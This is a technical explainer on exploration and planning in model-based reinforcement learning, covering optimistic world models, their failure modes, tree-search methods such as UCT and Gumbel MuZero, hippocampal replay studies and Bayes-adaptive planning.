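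An agent that plans with a faulty model may find a plan that does not work, or find no plan although one exists. Chitnis and colleagues regard a plan that does not work as ideal for exploration, because carrying it out produces the data that the model lacks. Finding no plan is the harmful case, because the agent then has nothing to try. Their agent takes a random action if it finds no plan after several attempts.

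With this fallback, and under mild assumptions about the planner, the learner and the environment, the model provably converges to the true one almost surely. The method also outperformed several earlier ones across six tasks. The proof assumes that the agent chooses goals for their novelty. An agent that pursued only reward would have no reason to try a plan with a lower predicted reward than its usual route.

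For an agent that does want reward, optimism guarantees success under a precise condition. Suppose the model never underrates any policy, so that its predicted value $\hat J(\pi)$ is at least the true value $J(\pi)$ for every $\pi$. Suppose also that the agent has settled on a policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest predicted value and that experience has confirmed this value. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

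$$J(\pi) \le \hat J(\pi) \le \hat J(\hat\pi) = J(\hat\pi)$$

If the model never underrates an untried policy and predicts that none will do better than the agent's current policy, then no alternative is better. The model may still overrate many paths that the agent never tries, but these errors do no harm because even the inflated predictions are no higher than what the agent already gets. This guarantee fails if the model is pessimistic, because an untried policy may be better than its prediction by any amount.

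### Irreversible steps and too many untried actions

The argument assumes that a mistake does little harm and that the agent can carry on afterwards. Hitting a wall in the maze wastes only one step. Suppose the untried square might hold a pit that destroys the agent. If the row is open, the agent earns 0.73 per episode from then on instead of 0.39, but if there is a pit, it never earns anything again. Going right raises the expected total only if the chance of a pit is below about 47%. An agent that plans as if unknown squares were safe would go right even if that chance were 99%, because its model leaves the chance out and the agent would be destroyed before it could use experience to correct the model.

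The guarantees exclude such cases by assumption. Mete and colleagues require that the expected time to get from any state to any other be finite under every policy, so no action can permanently cut the agent off from part of its world. Many real tasks don't meet this requirement. A robot can fall down a flight of stairs, and a software agent can delete the only copy of a file.

Optimism also leads to too much exploration when there are many states and actions. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* cites a theorem that every algorithm has some environment in which it needs a number of exploratory steps proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. The best methods come close to this bound, which is far lower than the exponential number of steps that dithering needs in deep sea. But if a state is described by just 100 yes-or-no features, there are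 about $10^{30}$ possible states. Danihelka's optimistic agent had the same problem on a small scale when it tried nearly every available action.

In practice, agents that are optimistic about everything also spend a long time near where they started. Chitnis and colleagues note that earlier methods extending R-MAX to worlds of objects and relations tended to explore locally and cautiously, leaving distant regions untouched. Generalisation helps because one failed attempt can correct the predictions for many similar places, but it can also remove the agent's optimism about a place that only looks similar.

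### Optimistic world models

Kumar and Becker's rule requires the agent to search over all models and find the best policy for each, which is hard even in modest problems. *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and Kumar) describes doing this efficiently as an important open problem. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximate way to apply the rule to neural networks.

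They started from DreamerV3, a leading method that trains a world model on real experience and then trains its policy entirely on trajectories imagined by that model. This division of labour is close to certainty equivalence, so it can fall into the same trap. They added one term to the world model's training loss, in simplified notation

$$-\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \log p(s_{\ell+1} \mid s_\ell, a_\ell) \;-\; \eta \sum_{\ell} H_\ell$$

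The sums run over the steps of an imagined trajectory. The *advantage*, $A_\ell$, measures how much better the outcome from step $\ell$ onward was than the agent's value estimate. Training therefore makes imagined transitions more likely when they turn out better than estimated, and less likely when they turn out worse. $H_\ell$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, and rewarding it keeps the predictions from becoming too certain. The ordinary loss still pulls the model towards the real data, so the tilt towards good outcomes should matter most where data are scarce.

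The weights are tiny, with $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.000003$. Performance fell sharply when the researchers raised $\alpha$ to 0.1. They kept $\alpha$ constant during training, although the theory requires it to shrink. They also have no convergence proof for the neural-network version. In one timing test, the extra term lengthened training from 115 to 138 minutes.

The clearest gains came in simulated control tasks with rare rewards. In a task where a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright, the median score rose from 1.5 to 28 when the agent received joint positions, and from 0 to 36 when it received images. The maximum score is 1,000, so the task remains largely unsolved. In a similar task with a pole on a cart, the two medians rose from about 760 to 784 and 791.

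The main result comes from Atari 100K, a benchmark of 26 games with about two hours of play each. Scores are on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The optimistic version averaged 152.7%, compared with 97.5% for DreamerV3, a gain of 55.2 points. Almost all of this gain came from two games. The table shows raw scores over ten runs and each game's contribution to the gain.

| Game | Mean, DreamerV3 | Mean, optimistic | Median, DreamerV3 | Median, optimistic | Points of the gain |
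|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 | 16,816 | 8,955 | 7,215 | 30.6 |
| Up N Down | 24,954 | 91,717 | 14,185 | 51,325 | 23.0 |
| Private Eye | 894 | 1,676 | 100 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 22 games | | | | | 1.6 |

Krull and Up N Down accounted for 97% of the gain. Without them, the average rises only from about 70% to 72%. The mean score rose in 14 games and fell in 11. Krull's median score fell, so its higher mean comes from a few exceptionally high runs. Up N Down improved in typical runs, but Mete and colleagues class it as a game with frequent rewards, so its improvement is weak evidence about delayed payoffs.

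The researchers single out Private Eye and Freeway as games with rare rewards. In Private Eye, about half the runs stayed at 100 points or less, although with much longer training the optimistic version averaged nearly twice as much as DreamerV3. In Freeway, neither version scored. When the researchers added the same term to STORM, another world-model method, its mean Freeway score rose from 0 to 6.4, but its median stayed at 0.

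The form of the loss suggests one reason for these zeros. The tilt can make a good outcome more likely only if the model already imagines it sometimes. If no imagined trajectory contains a reward, the advantages give no useful direction, much as reweighting unrewarded experience did not help Vashishtha's agent in deep sea.

SOMBRL, a method Sukhija and colleagues proposed in 2025, is optimistic because it estimates how uncertain the model is and favours what the model is uncertain about. *Optimistic World Models* was designed to work without that estimate.

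### Unintended optimism

A model can also be optimistic by accident, and planning makes this worse because the planner tends to choose routes that the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares ten routes that are each truly worth 0.30, and its model misjudges each one by a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest predicted value will average about 0.45, so the agent will usually leave its detour, worth 0.39, for a route worth 0.30. With 1,000 such routes, the highest prediction will average about 0.62.

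*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how hard it is to rule this out. In the paper's terms, a model is *exploitable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that when the agent may choose from a large enough set of policies, such as all those that can change over time, a model must either rank all policies exactly as the environment does, treat them all as equal, or be exploitable. A model that misses only some of the differences between policies must therefore get at least one other difference backwards.

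The theorem does not show that a planner will find the reversed pair, or that the mistake will be costly. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before reversals above a chosen size become possible. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error in one small region can change how a planner ranks actions even when the model predicts well overall.

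Predicting a wall or an opening that isn't there makes a model exploitable in this sense, but only the false opening attracts the planner. If the agent tries the opening and updates its model, the mistake is the kind of failed plan that Chitnis and colleagues welcome. The mistake does lasting damage when the model is frozen, or when people use the model to judge a robot's actions without carrying them out.

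Xu, Hu and colleagues found in *World Models Dream of Success* (October 2026) that world models for robots have this problem. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions partway through, for instance by loosening the grip or letting go of an object too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They then gave the altered actions to released world models. On LIBERO-Goal, a suite of simulated tasks, one model predicted success for 79% of 484 verified failures. Further training on the official data left the figure at about 80%.

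The average over four suites was lower, at about 50%, but the low figures don't mean the model predicted well. On the suite where it wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, it also predicted failure for over 99% of successes. On all four suites, it distinguished success from failure about as well as guessing would.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the data. A model that sees only one action in each situation can fit the outcomes perfectly without learning how a different action would have changed them. Borkar and Varaiya described the same problem, but there the agent's own policy chose the actions, while here a human demonstrator did. For untried actions, the robot's model predicted success on some suites and failure on another.

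To fix this, they trained the model on the altered demonstrations and their true outcomes. False predictions of success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 30%, though the average over four training runs was 38%. The model also became better at distinguishing success from failure, although it rejected 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%. On a physical robot arm, one retrained model gave success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failures, compared with 27 of 30 for a model trained only on successful demonstrations. The failures had to be informative, since an equal number from the robot's own ordinary attempts widened the gap between predicted values for success and failure by far less. Average task success in simulation hardly changed, at 96.6% compared with 96.8%.

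This kind of optimism would do little for exploration even if failures were harmless. A greedy agent can only prefer one untried action to another if their values differ, and the released model gave successful and failed actions almost the same value on average.

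## Choosing which untried paths to simulate

An agent with a suitably optimistic model must still choose which paths to simulate. With four actions available at each move, there are 64 three-move paths, 4,096 six-move paths, and about 16.8 million ($4^{12}$) twelve-move paths. An agent that simulated ten random twelve-move paths per real step would need, on average, about 1.7 million real steps to simulate one particular path.

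Simulating only the moves with the highest current values would be no better. In the worked example, such a simulation would follow the ten-step detour every time, because "right" from the start square still has a value of 0. The agent would fail to explore in simulation for the same reason it fails in reality. But a bad simulated move takes computing time without losing any reward, so an agent can be far more adventurous in simulation. Danihelka points out that the policies used in simulation and in reality can be completely different.

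### Random trajectories and backward sweeps

Random trajectories can follow any path, but the chance of simulating a given path falls by a factor of four with each extra move. How the agent combines the results also matters. Danihelka's agent values each simulated square by its best known action, so one lucky trajectory can be enough to raise the value of the first step. Tulane University's *Planning and Learning* describes the simplest Monte Carlo search, which, like GORP, instead compares first actions by their average return over many runs. A first step with one excellent continuation and dozens of poor ones therefore gets a low score.

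Prioritized sweeping works backwards from states whose values have changed, so it doesn't have to choose paths by guesswork. It also saves work by storing one value per state. On an open grid, the 16.8 million twelve-move paths pass through only 313 different squares, which have 1,252 actions in total. The saving depends on the agent recognising when two paths have led to the same state, which is easy on a grid and harder with camera images or text.

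A sweep can start only from a value that has changed, so it misses any reward that the agent has not found and the model does not predict. It also needs a model that can list the states leading into a given state. When the agent discovers a wall, it has to delete the old link, or the sweep will keep passing value through the wall. Danihelka warns that the sweep may not stop if the model keeps predicting rewards in new, unexplored states.

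### Tree search with a confidence bonus

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of simulated moves from the agent's current state, called the *root*. Each simulation starts at the root and picks one action at every state until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. The search adds that state, estimates its value by random play or with a neural network, and updates the average value of each action that led there. The rule for picking actions determines which paths get simulated.

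In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed treating every state in the tree as a separate bandit problem. Their algorithm, UCT (*upper confidence bounds applied to trees*), picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return of the simulations that took action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $N(s)$ is the number that passed through $s$. The constant $C_p$ sets the size of the bonus. With $C_p = 1/\sqrt{2}$, this is the UCB1 rule for bandits.

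Suppose the agent in the worked example has run 20 simulations from the start square, with the following results.

| Action | Simulations | Average return | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 12 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Right | 2 | 0.15 | 1.73 | 1.88 |
| Down | 3 | 0.15 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| Left | 3 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 1.46 |

A greedy search would simulate "up" again. UCT simulates "right", although its average is less than half as high, because it has the fewest simulations and so the largest bonus. If that simulation returns 0, the total for "right" drops to about 1.52 and "down" is next, at 1.57. The bonus of a neglected action keeps growing, so UCT eventually simulates it again.

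Kocsis and Szepesvári point out that a search that can ignore half the actions at every step cuts the work for depth $D$ by a factor of $2^D$. With four actions and twelve moves, that means searching 4,096 paths instead of 16.8 million. They proved that the probability of their algorithm, UCT, recommending the wrong first action falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. In random game trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20, UCT settled on the right move after examining about as many positions as alpha-beta, the classic method for searching game trees.

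However, the proof allows convergence to take an extremely long time. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a chain of $D$ steps where the agent can stop or go on at each one. With $D = 20$, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on. Only an agent that goes on to the end gets 1. Every simulation that goes a little further and then stops lowers the average reward for going on, so nearly all of UCT's simulations stop early. The number of simulations UCT needs to find the reward of 1 grows as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with $D$.

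Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the proof and extended it to the selection rule of AlphaGo and its successors, assuming a network that gives the two actions equal probability. For 20 steps and one typical setting, their formula gives a minimum of $2^{256}$ simulations, or about $10^{77}$ (the paper prints $2^{2048}$). A complete tree of that depth has only about a million paths, so an exhaustive search would finish quickly. They also note that the bound does not apply to a search that never repeats a finished path.

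As in deep sea, partial progress along the chain looks worse than no progress. UCT scores a branch by the average result of its simulations there, plus a bonus. The bonus allows for noise in that average, but not for the chance that an unsimulated path is much better. Coquelin and Munos also analysed a safer rule that gives each state the highest upper bound among its successors, but the amount of simulation it needs still grows with the number of complete paths, $2^D$. To reduce this, they had to assume that neighbouring paths have similar values. Efficient search therefore relies on an assumption about what the agent has not tried, as a useful model does.

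### A learned prior and a small budget

AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2018, uses a neural network to decide where to look. The network's policy gives each action a probability $P(s,a)$, the *prior*, and the search picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

An untried action with a prior of 0.001 gets a hundredth of the bonus of one with a prior of 0.1. This makes the search efficient when the network is right, but it also makes the search neglect good actions that the network underrates. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root. After the search, it trains the network to match the share of simulations that each action received. MuZero, its successor, uses a learned model instead of the rules of the game.

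This works well with hundreds of simulations per move. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows how it can fail with few. In its example, three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1 and prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that sampled actions from the prior would earn 0.2 on average, but an agent that simulates only the two most probable actions and takes the better one earns 0.

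Without noise, AlphaZero's formula picks the same two actions. After one simulation of the first action, that action's bonus is proportional to 0.25, so the formula picks the second, at 0.3. The network then trains towards probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which makes it even less likely to try the third action, the only good one. Adding noise at the root sometimes leads the search to try the third action, but it can also make a good policy worse.

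Danihelka and colleagues replaced the noise with a way of sampling that guarantees an improvement on average. The agent draws a random number $g(a)$ for each action from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the action's prior. The action with the highest sum is an exact random draw from the network's policy, and the $n$ highest are $n$ different draws. The agent simulates these $n$ actions and takes the one that maximises

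$$g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where $q(a)$ is the value found by simulation and $\sigma$ is any increasing function. Without the last term, the agent would simply be following its network. Adding a term that increases with value can only make it switch to an action that is at least as good, so its average result cannot be worse than the network's. In the example, the third action is among two such draws with probability 0.49. If $\sigma$ is steep enough for it to win whenever it is drawn, the agent earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 for the network alone.

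The guarantee requires correct values for the simulated actions. It also covers average reward, not exploration, so an action that the network rates very low will still rarely be simulated.

A related change affects what the network learns about actions the search leaves out. The new method assigns these actions the network's estimate of the average value under its current policy, which would ideally be 0.2 in the example. If the agent simulates the first two actions and finds that both are worth 0, their probabilities drop because they are below this average. The third action's probability then rises, even though the agent has not simulated it.

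When there are more simulations than sampled actions, the agent uses *Sequential Halving*. For example, with 16 actions and 200 simulations, it divides the simulations into four equal rounds, shares each round equally among the remaining actions, and drops the worse half after each. Danihelka and colleagues chose this method because only the final choice at the root affects the agent. UCB-style rules also try to avoid poor rewards during the search, which matters when the rewards are real but not when they are simulated. Domshlak and Feldman likewise conclude in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best tree search for an agent choosing its next action.

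In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move during training, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again needed only two. In full-size Go with 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or outperformed MuZero. The method therefore helps most when few simulations are available. Both versions still benefited from varying the moves they actually played during training.

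### Search methods since 2022

Later researchers applied Gumbel search to new problems, such as exact optimisation in *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) and continuous control in *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026). Others studied problems it leaves unsolved. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) reports that Gumbel MuZero made better decisions in tic-tac-toe when, during training, it also tried actions it had not rated as good.

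*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) carries the model's uncertainty back to the root of the search along with the values, so the search can direct exploration in the real environment. The resulting agent solved variants of deep sea that standard AlphaZero and MuZero practically could not. It was also much faster than an otherwise equivalent agent that did not use search to estimate uncertainty.

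Extra search can also make language models less accurate. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) used tree search to choose each line of a model's written reasoning. It compared AlphaZero's selection rule with ReSCALE, the paper's own version of Gumbel search, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and a number puzzle (Game24). The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

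| Search | GSM8K, medium budget | GSM8K, large budget | Game24, medium budget | Game24, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style | 56.7 | 53.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| ReSCALE | 57.9 | 58.4 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

In the wrong answers examined, the AlphaZero-style search had used most of its simulations on a few paths that looked good early, and allowing more simulations made this worse. In a separate test on the maths problems, removing Sequential Halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7, so sharing the simulations evenly mattered more than randomness. The experiment shows how a selection rule can waste simulations, but it used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, so it doesn't show how much today's models would gain from a better rule.

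Running many tree searches in parallel does not automatically explore more paths, because modern tree search is mostly deterministic and copies that start from the same state simulate nearly the same paths. In *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) had each copy draw its path at random from a deliberately evened-out version of the search policy. When several copies still reached the same new state, the search counted their identical evaluations as one piece of evidence. The method matched or beat the usual parallel tree search methods in games, robot control and Sokoban played with a language model.

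The latest refinement concerns how far to trust each result. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, update the policy by

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\cdot\frac{\hat A(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\hat A(a)$ is the estimated advantage of action $a$ over the current policy, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. The constants $\tau$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the policy responds. An action with a very uncertain estimate keeps roughly its old probability, whether the estimate is high or low. UCT would give the same action a bonus, because it is used to choose what to simulate next, whereas this rule is used to update the policy from the simulation results.

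In 9×9 Go, the new rule raised Gumbel AlphaZero's playing strength by 108 Elo points, enough to win about 65% of games against the original. Adding a network output that predicts the value of each action separately increased the lead to 277 points, or about 83% of games, although the same output made the original version weaker.

### Which options are worth thinking through

People also have to choose which options to simulate. Earlier research shows that they mostly imagine options they already consider good. After hearing an insult start an argument, they imagine a tactful remark in its place, but they rarely imagine an insult after hearing a tactful remark. In *On the instrumental value of hypothetical and counterfactual thought*, Icard, Cushman and Knobe asked whether this habit is useful.

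People choose an option too often when they overvalue it and tend to overlook it when they undervalue it. As with errors in a model, a greedy agent's real trials expose only overvaluation. Simulation is the agent's only chance to correct undervaluation, which seems to be a reason to simulate options that look bad.

Icard and colleagues' results mostly point the other way. They simulated agents with 10, 25 or 100 possible actions, each with a fixed probability of success. On four trials out of five, the agent chose an action to think about and learned whether it would have succeeded. On the fifth, it acted on its current estimates. The agents differed only in which actions they thought about: those with high estimates, those with low estimates, those that would be most informative, a UCB-style mixture of promising and little-explored ones, or random ones.

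The mixture did best in almost every setting. Thinking about promising actions usually beat both random choice and pure information-seeking. Icard and colleagues explain that an agent needs to tell its best option from its second best, but gains little from knowing which of its bad options is worst. Some low estimates are mistaken, but most are roughly right, so checking them all wastes effort.

The exception was an environment with one or two very good actions and many poor ones. With 25 actions, the agent that thought about promising options settled on the first fairly good one it found, while the information-seeking agent worked through them all and found the best. With 100 actions, there were too many to work through, and the advantage disappeared. In a version where the agent could compare several options before acting, information-seeking helped even when the agent could compare 20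 of the 25.

Tasks with delayed payoffs are likely to resemble this exception, because a single good path may begin with a step that looks worse than the alternatives. The experiments did not include such paths, since each action led straight to success or failure. They also drew the agents' imagined outcomes from the true probabilities, as if the agents had a perfect model. The results therefore support preferring promising options when an agent chooses among single actions, but are weaker evidence for doing so when it searches for a route.

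### Replay in the hippocampus

Rats seem to rehearse routes too. *Place cells* are neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. While a rat pauses or sleeps, these cells often fire in rapid sequences, called *replay*, that match routes through its surroundings.

Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized Memory Access Explains Planning and Hippocampal Replay*, proposed that the brain picks the memories whose replay would most improve future reward. Their measure for replaying a step from state $s$ is the product of two quantities:

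$$\text{priority} = \text{gain} \times \text{need}$$

*Gain* is how much better the agent would choose in $s$ after the update. *Need* is how often it expects to visit $s$, with later visits discounted. Prioritized sweeping has no equivalent of need, so it may update states that the agent will never reach.

In Mattar and Daw's simulations of a straight track and a maze, replay tended to run backwards after the agent reached a reward, because gain was highest near the reward. It tended to run forwards before the agent set off, because need was highest for the places just ahead. Recordings from rats show both patterns. In rats, a larger reward also increases backward replay in particular, and the model reproduces this.

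Not all the evidence suggests planning, however. *Hippocampal Replay Reflects Specific Past Experiences Rather Than a Plan for Subsequent Choice* (Gillespie et al., 2021) found that replay in rats favoured places where the rats had previously been rewarded and places they had not visited recently, and did not predict where they went next. This fits the idea that replay maintains memories.

Even if Mattar and Daw are right about known routes, their rule would not find the shortcut in the worked example. Suppose a strictly greedy agent stands at the start square and can replay predicted moves as well as remembered ones. Updating "right" from the start square or the first middle square has no gain, because the next square is still worth 0. Updating "right" from the second middle square has a gain, because that move leads to a square worth 1, but the agent never expects to reach the second middle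 square, so the need is 0. All three priorities are therefore 0, although the three updates together would raise the value of "right" at the start from 0 to 0.73. Some randomness in the agent's policy would make the need positive, but small.

In *Hippocampal Place Cells Construct Reward Related Sequences through Unexplored Space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) looked for rehearsal of paths that rats had not yet walked. The rats ran along the stem of a T-shaped track. A transparent barrier blocked both arms, but the rats could see that only one held food. After the rats rested, the researchers removed the barrier and let them walk the arms. This showed which cells represented which part of each arm. During the earlier rest, cells had already fired in sequences matching the arm with food, but the researchers found no such effect for the empty arm.

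This *preplay* looks like simulation of an untried path towards a known reward, but there are other explanations. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2011), in *Preplay of Future Place Cell Sequences by Hippocampal Cellular Assemblies*, had reported sequences that matched a track before the animals had experienced it. They suggested that the brain has a stock of ready-made sequences and assigns some of them to each new place. If so, a match need not mean that the animal was imagining the route. The difference between the two arms is harder to explain this way, unless seeing the food affected which sequences the brain assigned to the arm with the food.

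In *Trajectory Events across Hippocampal Place Cells Require Previous Experience*, Silva, Feng and Foster (2015) questioned whether preplay exists, because they found no sequences for new tracks before rats had run on them. Their study does not directly contradict the T-maze result, since those rats had seen the arms and the food beforehand, but it makes independent replication of that result more important. The T-maze experiment also did not test whether disrupting the sequences would change the rats' choices, so it cannot show that preplay guided them.

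*Exploring Replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) extends Mattar and Daw's rule to an agent that is unsure about its surroundings, such as whether a barrier still blocks a shortcut. The agent calculates gain and need over its possible future beliefs as well as its locations. Replay can then carry the benefit of finding the barrier open back to the agent's current position, which gives the agent a reason to go and check. The model offers an explanation for existing recordings that suggest exploratory replay, and predicts which replay sequences should appear when an animal is uncertain. Experimenters have not yet established whether such sequences cause animals to explore.

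## Planning for what will be learned

An agent might try a path it has only simulated because its model predicts a reward there, or because it may learn something that improves its later choices. Plain lookahead includes only the first reason, since it just adds up predicted rewards. That is why the perfect planner in deep sea stayed away from the chest. An optimistic model gets such an agent to explore by overstating the reward, but an agent that plans for what it will learn can explore without that overstatement.

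### What one trial is worth

Suppose arm A in the lock-out example pays 0.6 for certain instead of 0.5. Arm B still succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.2, and the agent considers the two equally likely, so B's expected reward is 0.55. A greedy agent never tries B because 0.55 is less than 0.6.

Suppose the agent has two rounds. If it takes A twice, it earns 1.2. If it tries B first, it can choose again after seeing the result.

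| Result of the trial | Probability | B's expected reward afterwards | Second choice | Expected reward in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.55 | 0.77 | B | 0.77 |
| Failure | 0.45 | 0.28 | A | 0.60 |

The second round is then worth $0.55 \times 0.773 + 0.45 \times 0.6 = 0.425 + 0.27 = 0.695$ on average. With the 0.55 from the trial itself, the total is 1.245, slightly more than 1.2. Over ten rounds, an agent that tries B once and then keeps to the better arm earns

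$$0.55 + 9 \times 0.695 = 6.805$$

compared with 6.0 for taking A every time.

The *value of information* is the gain in expected reward from being able to choose better after learning something. Here the whole gain comes from success, because after a failure the agent goes back to A and earns what it would have earned anyway. A success has probability 0.55 and moves the agent to an arm whose expected reward is 0.173 higher, so the trial adds 0.095 to the expected reward of every later round. The trial reduces expected reward by 0.05 only once, so one later round is enough to make up for it. The trial's value now depends on the number of remaining rounds, which made no difference to the greedy agent.

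A trial has no value by itself if no result could change the agent's choice, but it can be worthwhile as part of a longer plan. If A yielded 0.8, a single success would raise the estimate for B to only 0.77, and the agent would stay with A. Two successes in a row would raise it to 0.87. A plan to try B, try it again if it succeeds, and keep it if it succeeds twice yields more than A alone if there are at least 12 rounds.

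The same reasoning applies to the shortcut in the grid. Suppose that either the row to the goal is open or a wall stands right next to the start. Going right is worth 0.73 if the row is open and 0.35 if the wall is there, while the known detour is worth 0.39. An agent that plans one episode at a time goes right only if it estimates the chance of an open row at more than about 10%. If it also counts 100 later episodes in which it could use the open row, a chance of about 0.1% is enough.

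### Belief as part of the state

The figure of 6.805 assumes that the agent commits itself after one trial. To find the best plan that reacts to every result, the agent can treat its belief as part of the state. Let $q$ be the probability that B is the 0.9 arm, so that B's expected reward is $m = 0.2 + 0.7q$. With $n$ rounds left, the best expected total satisfies

$$V_n(q) = \max\big\{\,0.6 + V_{n-1}(q),\;\; m + m\,V_{n-1}(q^{+}) + (1-m)\,V_{n-1}(q^{-})\,\big\}$$

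The first option, A, leaves the belief unchanged. The second, B, raises it to $q^{+}$ or lowers it to $q^{-}$ by Bayes' rule. This is an ordinary Bellman equation containing only rewards, with no curiosity bonus, random actions or inflated estimates. The agent explores because some of the belief states it can reach are worth more than its current one.

For ten rounds, the equation gives an expected total reward of about 7.03. An agent that knew from the start which kind of arm B was would average 7.5. Under the best plan, the agent never tries B again if the first trial fails. If B succeeds and then fails, its expected reward is 0.45, below A's 0.6, but with eight rounds left the agent still tries it again.

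Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, set out the general form, the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. Its states are pairs $\langle s, h\rangle$ of an ordinary state and the history of everything the agent has done and seen. The history determines the belief. If the agent takes action $a$ and lands in $s'$, the history grows to $has'$, and the probability of this is

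$$P^{+}\big(\langle s,h\rangle, a, \langle s', has'\rangle\big) = \int p(s' \mid s,a)\, P(p \mid h)\, dp$$

The agent averages the predictions of all the models $p$ it considers possible, weighting each by its probability given the history so far. A simulated step therefore changes both the simulated state and the simulated belief. The perfect planner in deep sea also averaged over its beliefs, but it kept that average fixed throughout its plan, so it never learned what was in the chest on any simulated trip.

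A Bayes-adaptive agent still takes the action with the highest value, which is why Guez and colleagues call its policy greedy. Its choices are the best that any agent with the same initial beliefs could make.

### The cost, and a search that avoids most of it

The number of belief states grows very quickly. In a maze where each of $k$ untried moves may be open or blocked, the agent can know that a move is open, know that it is blocked, or not know, which makes $3^k$ combinations. With 100 such moves there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ combinations, each paired with every square the agent might occupy. Exact planning is therefore feasible only for the smallest problems.

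Guez and colleagues approximate it with BAMCP, a Monte Carlo tree search algorithm that runs UCT on histories instead of states. Applying UCT directly would require the agent to update its belief at every simulated step, which takes a lot of computation for all but the simplest kinds of belief. BAMCP instead runs each simulation with a single model drawn from the belief the agent holds at the start, without updating that belief. It draws only the parts of the model that the simulation reaches, which made planning about 35 times as fast in one maze.

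Suppose the agent in the two-armed example runs 1,000 simulations that begin with B. About 500 of them use the good version of B, and 450 of these succeed. The other 500 use the poor version, and 100 of these succeed. So 550 simulations reach the point in the tree labelled "B succeeded", and 450 of them, or 82%, use the good version. Bayes' rule gives the same 82%, so the agent gets the right proportions of good and poor versions without calculating beliefs inside the tree.

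This works only if the simulated agent bases its choices on the history and doesn't know which model it is in. An agent that knew the model would take B in the good simulations and A in the others. It would expect 0.75 in every round, so a trial would appear to provide no useful information.

BAMCP provably converges to the best plan as the number of simulations grows. In tests with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, it earned the most reward in all four benchmark problems. Its lead over the next best method was negligible on a nine-state problem (387.6 against 386), but larger on a 10 by 10 grid (32.7 against 21.8) and in a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect (965 against 818). The 818 is a published result without timing information. A standard form of Q-learning reached 195 in the maze. BAMCP also worked on an infinite grid, where methods that first solve a sampled or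 average model cannot run directly.

BAMCP can converge slowly when the options are nearly equal. In one bandit test, the uncertain arm had a lower average reward than the safe one, but choosing it gave a slightly higher total discounted reward (10.088 versus 10.084). Like UCT, which it builds on, BAMCP is also slow to find a good path among poor ones.

### The best plan may stop on the wrong arm

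Planning for information perfectly does not guarantee that the agent ever finds the best action. Suppose the agent in the example plays for ever with a discount factor of 0.9, and its first trial of B fails. B's expected reward is now 0.28, so another trial would cost 0.32. Even if that trial were certain to reveal which kind of arm B was, the agent would gain only

$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.3 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.3 \times 9 = 0.30$$

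That is less than 0.32, and a real trial reveals less than the full truth, so the agent with the best possible plan returns to A for good. If B is the 0.9 arm, this happens at least one time in ten, and the agent then earns 0.6 instead of 0.9.

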